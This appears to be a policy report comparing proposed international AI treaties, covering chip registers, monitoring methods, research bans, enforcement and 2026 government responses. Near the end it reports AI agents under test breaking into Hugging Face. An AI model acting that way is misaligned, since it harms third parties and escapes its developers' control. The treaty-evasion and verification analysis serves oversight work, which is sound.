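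Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above the limit in its territory, move it to a facility declared to the ISIA, and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

Several smaller rules prevent chips from disappearing between updates. States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so that the agency can watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction, which stops an owner from writing off chips that still run. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site within 12 hours from an international airport.

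Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensating the owners.

They think the largest sites would be easy to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is conspicuous because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Police and regulators would then have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

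A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s at full speed would reach the training cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and a cluster of 100 would take just under four months. Inspectors might therefore miss sites large enough to break the treaty's main rule.

Scher and colleagues also consider registering chips in stages. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to comply within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would suit an agency that was still hiring, but it would give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

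### A cluster just under the limit

Some owners would not have to hide anything. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the largest group of chips that could stay off the register performs

16 × 990 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

Dividing each of the draft's limits by this speed gives the time the cluster would need to reach it, running day and night:

| Limit in the MIRI draft | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
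|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | 10^22 | 7 days |
| Post-training | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Training of new models | 10^24 | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers and run the chips at half speed. They get the same times because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. A developer who ran the chips at full speed with 8-bit numbers would need half as long, but real training rarely comes close to full speed.

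The chip limit protects the ban on training large new models fairly well, because a tip from an employee or a change in the rules could end a two-year project at any time.

The chip limit does much less to enforce the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. The owner of two ordinary servers could download a published model that a company had trained with several times 10^24 FLOP before the treaty, and reach the post-training limit in ten weeks. Going further would be illegal, and so would failing to report the run after the first week, but the servers would not appear in any register and no inspector would have a reason to visit. To make the post-training limit as slow to reach as the training cap, the parties would have to lower the chip limit to 1.6 H100s, which would affect many university laboratories and small companies. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower limit,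 but reaching 10^23 FLOP would then still take less than five months.

Owners could also combine their clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips in ten buildings would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if they could share the work efficiently. Under the draft, they would count as one cluster because they work on the same job, but an outsider would see only ten small, legal sets of servers. Training over slow connections is hard now, and the draft would ban research into making it easier.

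### Tracking new chips from the factory

A register of existing chips would soon be out of date if factories could sell new ones freely. Under Article VI, the agency would follow each AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and sale until someone installs it at a declared site. A factory the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

This is probably the most practical part of the system because, as Belfield described, there are few chip companies. TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues note one growing exception, China's own chip industry, which already produces some notable AI chips. China would have to let inspectors into factories that it built partly to escape foreign control.

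The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles is a precedent for monitoring chip factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes X-ray the vehicles that left. Chips are harder to recognise than missiles, so inspectors would need access to the production line as well as the gate.

The agency would have less control over loose chips sold one at a time. States would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when a buyer is assembling a large cluster. Scher and colleagues rejected compulsory registration of every chip because they expected few loose chips to remain once states had registered their clusters. That may have been a reasonable guess in 2025, but it becomes less reliable with each year that chips are sold before a treaty.

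### Monitoring what the chips do

Inspectors at declared sites would have to distinguish forbidden training from the permitted use of existing models. Article VII provides for continuous monitoring and lists possible methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the agency could rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. This resembles the second part of Shavit's system.

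The agency could also make training impractical by allowing only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so chips on slow cables could answer users' questions but could not train a large model efficiently. This limit would need little research, although a better method of training over slow connections would weaken it.

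Permanent inspectors are common in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world and over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. A seal on a container of uranium shows whether someone has opened it, but a camera in a data centre shows the same racks of machines whatever they are computing.

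Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to monitor. Both versions of the draft let the agency use different methods at sensitive sites, and in their version Scher and colleagues suggest more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. They admit that other states may find this unfair. This arrangement would also relax the checks at the sites where a government would most naturally put a secret project.

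If the agency cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This clause makes the system workable with today's tools, because anyone can verify that a machine has no power. It would also be very expensive, since a company could have to shut down a data centre just because the agency could not tell what its chips were doing.

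### Challenge inspections

Routine monitoring covers only declared sites, so the draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. A state with credible information about dangerous AI activities can request one, or the agency's own analysts can prompt one. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until they enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is useful because two servers would fit in a van. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

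In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each use their council veto to block an inspection of their own territory. The two countries would have to rely mostly on their own intelligence services to check on each other, and the draft forbids them from obstructing each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

Both versions follow the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its most important rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, whereas the MIRI draft requires the council to vote for it. Negotiators could copy the convention's rule almost word for word, and it would protect a small state that accused a large one. Even so, members of the convention requested no challenge inspections in its first 25 years, perhaps because a state that accuses another and finds nothing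 suffers diplomatically.

Twenty-four hours is enough time to stop a training run and delete the files, but not to remove a large data centre. Inspectors who found 1,000 undeclared chips would have proof of a violation, but if they found declared chips with empty memories, they would learn very little unless the chips themselves kept records.

The draft therefore also relies on people to report violations. It protects anyone who does so, cancels secrecy agreements that would stop them, and obliges states to offer them and their families asylum. Miotti's treaty also promises to protect whistleblowers, but it leaves this to each state, which may be the one breaking the rules.

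### Which tools are ready

Ansari sorts 20 technical methods by readiness. The most advanced already exist as working systems or prototypes. Others need engineering but no basic research, or are plausible but have no working prototype, or are only ideas. His ratings of the five monitoring methods show a clear pattern:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Miss chips that a company owns and runs itself |
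| Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity | Usable now with cooperative operators | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs engineering | Customers can split work between providers |
| Counters on the chip that record FLOP | Needs research | No working prototype |

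The software for recognising training has identified it with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Researchers tested the software on data from ordinary users, who had no reason to disguise their training. Ansari also reports that accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work over several providers.

Electricity use helps identify only large sites. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average load of 150 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s draw at most about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car, so no electricity company would notice a cluster at the MIRI limit. Nobody has published an estimate of how often electricity monitoring would raise false alarms.

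Counters on the chip would help most because they could measure the quantity that a treaty limits. Engineers have suggested three ways of building them. James Petrie's design scatters up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, each of which needs a licence to keep working and uses up an allowance as the chip computes. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. A later design by Petrie and others puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it would monitor everything that goes in and out. This is easier to protect but might slow the chip down, and nobody has published a solution. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that Nvidia built into H100s for finding faults. An owner could tamper with these through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined cheat.

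He concludes that the methods a treaty would most need are also the least mature, and argues that governments should settle for chips that show signs of tampering instead of waiting for tamper-proof ones. IAEA seals work on the same principle, since a state can break a seal but cannot easily hide that it has done so.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat who gets past one layer may still be caught by another. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The layers are also meant for AI projects with thousands of advanced chips, which are much easier to check than a cluster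 of 17.

### Reports and independent audits

Some proposals would check a developer's work directly. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in November on the legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Covering deployment matters because the MIRI draft mainly checks training.

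The MIRI draft has its own form of audit for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before a run starts, the developer's government must give the agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and let agency staff examine the data under supervision. The agency can ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the final one, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency would therefore collect copies of many companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

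Auditors with this kind of access could check things that a chip counter does not record, such as a model's perplexity score or the safeguards on a model in public use. But they can examine only the projects they know about, so they could supplement a chip register but not replace it. Their methods may also become outdated. Krywko reported in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

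### Years of research and months of negotiation

The estimates of how long secure chips would take come mostly from one source, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. As Ansari cites it, the paper estimates that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, and that enough of them would be in use after another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

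Scher and colleagues cite the same study's estimate that development would take two to five years if the chips have to withstand a capable state that cheats in secret and fears being caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could then add the new features to existing chips within one or two years, provided the authorities already know where the chips are, for a total of three to seven years. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the study appeared.

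Governments can agree on a text much faster than this. After Chernobyl they adopted two conventions in five months, and the first took effect a month later. If an AI disaster happened in January 2027 and governments moved at the same speed, they would have a treaty in June and the first chip registers in November. By Ansari's figures, chips that count their own FLOP would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then the agency would have to depend on resident inspectors, cameras, slow cables and switched-off machines.

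The inspection protocol that followed the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme took six years, partly because the IAEA tested new methods in the field before it wrote the rules. An AI agency founded in a hurry would have to write the rules first and test its methods afterwards. The MIRI draft allows for this by letting the agency change its methods without amending the treaty, but states would be signing before they knew how closely inspectors would eventually watch them.

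Starting the research after a disaster might also be too late. Monitoring factories is practical because a few companies make almost all advanced chips, and Ansari expects this concentration to last only about as long as the research would take. A government that wants the option of a verifiable treaty in the 2030s therefore has a reason to fund the research now.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still want the United States to speed up work on verification so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. They limit their recommendations to measures that are cheap or would be useful even if the feared risks never appear. Verification research meets this standard more easily than a cap on training, because a government can fund it without giving up any AI development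 or waiting for another country to agree.

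## Treaty terms: what is banned, when it starts and how it is enforced

If inspectors discover that a company trained a large AI model, the treaty's terms determine whether the company broke a rule and what other states may do about it. Three proposals from 2023 and 2025 have very different terms.

| | Miotti's treaty (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | MIRI draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Systems above the compute cap, and human-level AI or anything stronger | Development of models that AI safety institutes find too risky | Superintelligence, training above the compute cap, and some research |
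| When it starts | 60 days after two states ratify | Audits first, a pause after a warning | No clause |
| Response to a breach | Negotiation | Each state enforces the rules at home | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Article II of Miotti's treaty bans AI systems above the compute cap. It also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI, however little compute they need. The ban on human-level AI is useful because it would still apply if better training methods let a developer reach human ability with a hundredth of the permitted compute.

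The treaty's definition refers to "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but does not specify which tasks, which people or who decides whether a system qualifies. Two governments could reasonably disagree about whether the best models of 2026 already do. They could settle the dispute only by negotiating or by another peaceful method that both accept.

The MIRI draft avoids this argument. Its first article bans superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so Article II requires states to presume that anyone who trains AI above the legal limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors then need to prove only how much compute the developer used.

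Article I of the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, so the ban covers more behaviour than Miotti's, though it sounds narrower. Scher and colleagues want it to stop progress before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before it causes harm. Governments gave up those lasers fairly easily because few had invested much in them, whereas leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence. The protocol also leaves states free to test such lasers, which Scher and colleagues consider too weak a rule for AI.

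Campaigners have also moved towards banning superintelligence by name. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. In June 2026 an essay in the online magazine Persuasion called an international prohibition "the only solution". Its only named author is Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty and now runs ControlAI.

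The essay proposes that the United States first ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. The proposal has no compute cap, but Miotti still expects governments to monitor compliance through chips and data centres. He warns that within a few years developers may need so little hardware that monitoring becomes impossible. As evidence of political support, he lists people as far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. He also cites more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits on superintelligence.

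Miotti answers the charge that such an agreement is unrealistic by pointing out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison is generous to the proposal, because it leaves out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the campaigners' own reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country broke it.

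A ban on superintelligence alone would be the easiest of these bans to sign, since no government would have to give up anything it already has. But without a measurable limit below superintelligence, there might be no clear proof of a violation until it caused a disaster. The MIRI draft is the better model because it combines a broad purpose with a limit that inspectors can measure, although governments will find the limit much harder to accept than the purpose.

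### The ban on research

The MIRI draft's largest addition to the 2023 ideas is Article VIII, which restricts research. The version from If Anyone Builds It covers five kinds of work:

- better methods of developing or running the most advanced models;
- ways of training AI across many sites or on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning, the method behind current systems;
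- improvements in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The agency would decide which of this work to allow under monitoring and which to ban. Nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish banned research, and each state would have to punish people who did it.

The paper by Scher and colleagues is more lenient, restricting research on training methods only if the results would significantly raise general abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It explicitly allows work on particular uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. It would be easier to sign but harder to apply. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by less than 10 per cent a month, so a laboratory could call each month's progress insignificant.

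To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *If Anyone Builds It*, unlike the paper, would also let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication.

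They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but want to stop better methods from weakening the compute cap. They also worry that a different approach from today's could need so little compute that no cap would affect it.

The precedents for restricting information are mixed. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The United States also regulated encryption exports as weapons until 1996, but strong encryption software spread around the world anyway. A new AI training method would be as easy to copy. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily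 agreed not to do certain genetic experiments, but they were worried about the experiments themselves rather than the spread of information.

The plan also assumes that people do the AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI development much, but OpenAI has since said that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. To find out whether a permitted model is inventing better training methods, inspectors would have to read what it produces for its users.

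Article VIII could make a compute cap last much longer, but democratic parliaments would probably object to it more than to any article except the one on force. Negotiators could start with the ban on training methods designed to evade monitoring. That ban would affect far fewer people and would protect the inspections that the other limits depend on.

### A treaty between two small states

Miotti's treaty takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies it, so Malta and Fiji could bring it into force by themselves. They would have to stop everyone in their territory from using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, including many of the leading chatbots, while American and Chinese companies continued to build larger ones. The two states would meet in Geneva once a year to review the threshold, and they would have to negotiate about creating an international agency.

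The low requirement lets the treaty start with few members and add others without another negotiation, since it binds each new member 30 days after that member ratifies. The nuclear early-warning convention of 1986 needed only three states, which let it take effect a month after its adoption. A promise to warn of accidents helps even three countries, but a cap on training does little until the countries that train large models accept it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 after 50 states had ratified it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

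Requiring too many ratifications can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

Neither version of the MIRI draft has a clause on signature, ratification or entry into force, although several deadlines run from the day the treaty takes effect. Under the usual rule of international law, a treaty without such a clause takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound by it. That would suit a text negotiated by the United States and China alone, but at a conference of 190 governments it would let any one of them delay the treaty indefinitely.

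The paper version mostly replaces "shall not develop" with "does not develop". Diplomats normally use "shall" for binding duties, so lawyers would ask whether the text is a treaty or a political promise. A political promise would not need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, but the next president could abandon it more easily.

The simplest solution would be for the treaty to take effect once the United States, China and the main chip-making countries ratify it, and to let other states join at any time. Until then, signatories could apply some parts provisionally, such as the register of chips. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for a month in 2013 before becoming a member.

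### Signing before the warning

Scholefield and colleagues ask governments to sign the treaty before they are willing to stop AI development. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary by Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the paper's three authors work, lists the main terms. Some duties would apply from the beginning. Developers of models above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute they use, and governments would monitor the chip trade.

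The pause would come only if AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk because people might lose control of it or criminals might misuse it. States would then have to make sure its development stopped. The terms would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and the authors think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

This approach is attractive because governments agree on the response before anyone knows which country's companies will have to stop. After a shock, they would need only a finding by the institutes, which could take days, while negotiating a treaty takes months or years.

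But the summary describes the remedy both as a pause of AI and as a pause of the model that the institutes find too risky. If the pause covers only that model, competitors can continue, and companies have a reason to show the institutes as little as possible. If it covers all large models, one bad result could stop the entire industry, and governments would put heavy pressure on the institutes to avoid that.

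The institutes may also lack the evidence to declare a danger. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score, and nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would convince politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Such a trial could take months, and the developer might have a stronger model by then.

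Each institute may be able to do the most thorough tests only on models developed in its own country, so other countries would have to trust its results. The institutes also belong to governments, and in June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing the word "safety". In March 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

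The treaty would also need a voting rule. Scholefield and colleagues found institutes in seven places. Suppose seven institutes judge independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm.

| Institutes needed for a pause | Chance of a pause when the danger is real | Chance of a pause when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 30% |
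| Four of seven | 71% | 0.02% |
| All seven | 3% | Almost zero |

Requiring all seven institutes to agree on a pause would make the treaty almost useless, and letting any one of them order a pause would produce frequent false alarms. A majority vote looks much better, but the institutes share methods and often see the same evidence, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. None of the seven is Chinese, so China would have to accept a pause ordered by foreign institutes or get a vote of its own.

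Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a warning, because it may come only after someone has built a dangerous model. By then more chips would have spread, and some states might have built secret data centres.

The conditional treaty partly answers this, because the audits and the monitoring of chips begin immediately, so its permanent duties may be more useful than its trigger. The trigger would also work better if inaction led to a pause. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a clause of this kind. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could start a pause when a few institutes raise an alarm and end it after a month unless a majority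 confirms the danger.

Governments are more likely to sign this treaty than the other two, because it lets AI companies continue until something goes wrong. But it works only if officials recognise the danger in time and are willing to declare it.

### Sanctions and force

Miotti's treaty has no penalties for states. They are only asked to report suspected violators to the UN Security Council and to settle disputes peacefully. International law generally lets states suspend a treaty if another member seriously breaks it. Suspending a compute cap would mean training larger models too, which is the race the treaty is supposed to prevent.

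Article XI of the MIRI draft requires a government accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

A majority of the ISIA's council could find against any member. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, however, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself, so the penalties would apply mainly to other members.

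Article XII allows any member state to take Protective Actions, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain its targets and when it will stop, and may not annex territory or try to overthrow the government.

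The council reviews an attack only afterwards. This is more worrying because, under Article II, an unauthorised training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used to train a model in 2024, would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Force would still have to be proportionate, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it was.

The legal objection is serious because the UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a technology that does not yet exist. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Charter takes priority over other treaties, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of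 states that never joined it.

Scher and colleagues respond with examples of states acting anyway, including the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed and which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases are evidence that governments use force against dangerous technology, but they do not make it lawful. Scher and colleagues say the draft could have left force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do, but they included it because a clear threat should deter violations better and written rules make abuse less likely.

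Escalation is the other obvious danger, especially if the target has nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression and not to retaliate. A government that had just lost a data centre would find that promise hard to keep, and non-members would not have made it. Scher and colleagues want air strikes to be narrow, to follow failed diplomacy and to stop once the danger has ended. They think the threat of strikes is necessary because some leaders may mistakenly believe that superintelligence would benefit them.

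Another of their own examples suggests that using force can interrupt inspections. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspections, and UN inspectors did not return for almost four years.

Whether Article XII is reasonable depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that put the risk that high might accept some risk of war to avoid it, while one that thought the risk tiny would see Article XII as the greater danger.

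Critics also fear that the agreement would concentrate power, since it gives officials control over chips, training and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this control, and suggest international oversight, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But they think the present course is worse, because without an agreement they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not justify giving two governments all the votes, as the paper proposes.

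Sanctions and the surrender of hardware penalise violations, and many states already accept similar penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The clause on force adds less, because states keep their right of self-defence with or without the treaty. Few parliaments would ratify a treaty that authorises air strikes in advance. Negotiators could keep the limits on force and require a council vote before any attack. Miotti's essay in Persuasion suggests only export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries outside the agreement.

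### Leaving the treaty

Under Miotti's treaty, a state can leave with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 under a clause with the same notice period. A departing state would keep all its AI hardware, and other governments would have no power to stop it from exceeding the cap of 10^24 FLOP once the notice period ended. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10^20 operations a second at full speed, so it could pass the cap in less than three hours.

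The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. During that year, the departing state must hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every group of chips above the registration limit. The draft counts chips as advanced if they are made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the main processors in modern phones. Taiwan or South Korea could therefore lose much of its chip industry if it left. After leaving, a state could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

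Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond past treaties. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear bomb, in 2006. UN sanctions followed but did not stop its programme. They reason that if one country left the proposed treaty and raced to build superintelligence, others might follow.

However, a state that decides to leave may refuse to hand over its chips, and the other members would again have to rely on sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues mention three stronger methods that would not depend on the state's cooperation. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. Chips could require regular licences from several countries to keep working. Or governments could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

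Strict exit terms also make states more reluctant to join, particularly when others can change the rules. In the paper version, the United States and China can amend the agreement without the consent of other members. A country that disliked the new rules could leave only by giving up its chips. By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It* lets any single member block an amendment.

A fixed term might persuade more governments to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. A renewable ten-year term, with the strict exit terms applying only during that period, would give governments a date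 when they could leave and keep their chips.

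## What governments took up after the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 governments had their first chance to use these drafts after a shock. In April Anthropic announced that it was keeping a new AI model, Claude Mythos, from general release on safety grounds. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models shared by developers. METR investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

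The break-in comes closer than Mythos to Birkland's idea of a focusing event, because it was sudden and had an identifiable victim, while Mythos was a warning about harm that had not happened. Neither incident did damage across borders on the scale of Chernobyl, so 2026 was a fairly mild test of the 2023 drafts.

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Neither is binding. Most of the official responses came between 21 and 29 September, around the opening of the UN General Assembly.

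### The leaders' call for an institution

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The press often described it as a declaration by 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

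The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

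The statement has no legal force. It does not create an agency, set the thresholds or establish a testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also contains no call to slow down or stop.

The proposed institution would be much weaker than the ones in the drafts. The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have restricted a company's deployment of its models, and the ISIA in the MIRI draft could have shut down chips, but the leaders' institution would only call a meeting. It is close to the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, in that the warning sign would be agreed in advance, but the response would not be. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would have to negotiate the response during the emergency.

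The sponsors seem to have kept the text vague so that absent governments could join later. According to the Romanian site DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to "leave the options open" so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take it up because both groups are smaller and more focused.

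Campaigners called the statement too timid. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argued that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged every country to license AI systems before development and before release, and to halt work on AI that improves itself.

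Spielkamp has a good point about speed, since prosecutors could act on a break-in without a new treaty. But existing law mostly punishes damage after it happens, and a country can easily enforce its law only against companies that have staff, assets or customers there.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the leaders' call the day it appeared. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he had gone further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within twelve months. His request is not binding, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to lead the effort.

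### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in the same week as the leaders' call. They agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave a similar account, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, so the AI channel was part of a wider effort to prevent misunderstandings.

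*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that neither government explained which incidents the channel is for or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel was still not operating by 16 November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that senior officials had mostly been contacting each other directly.

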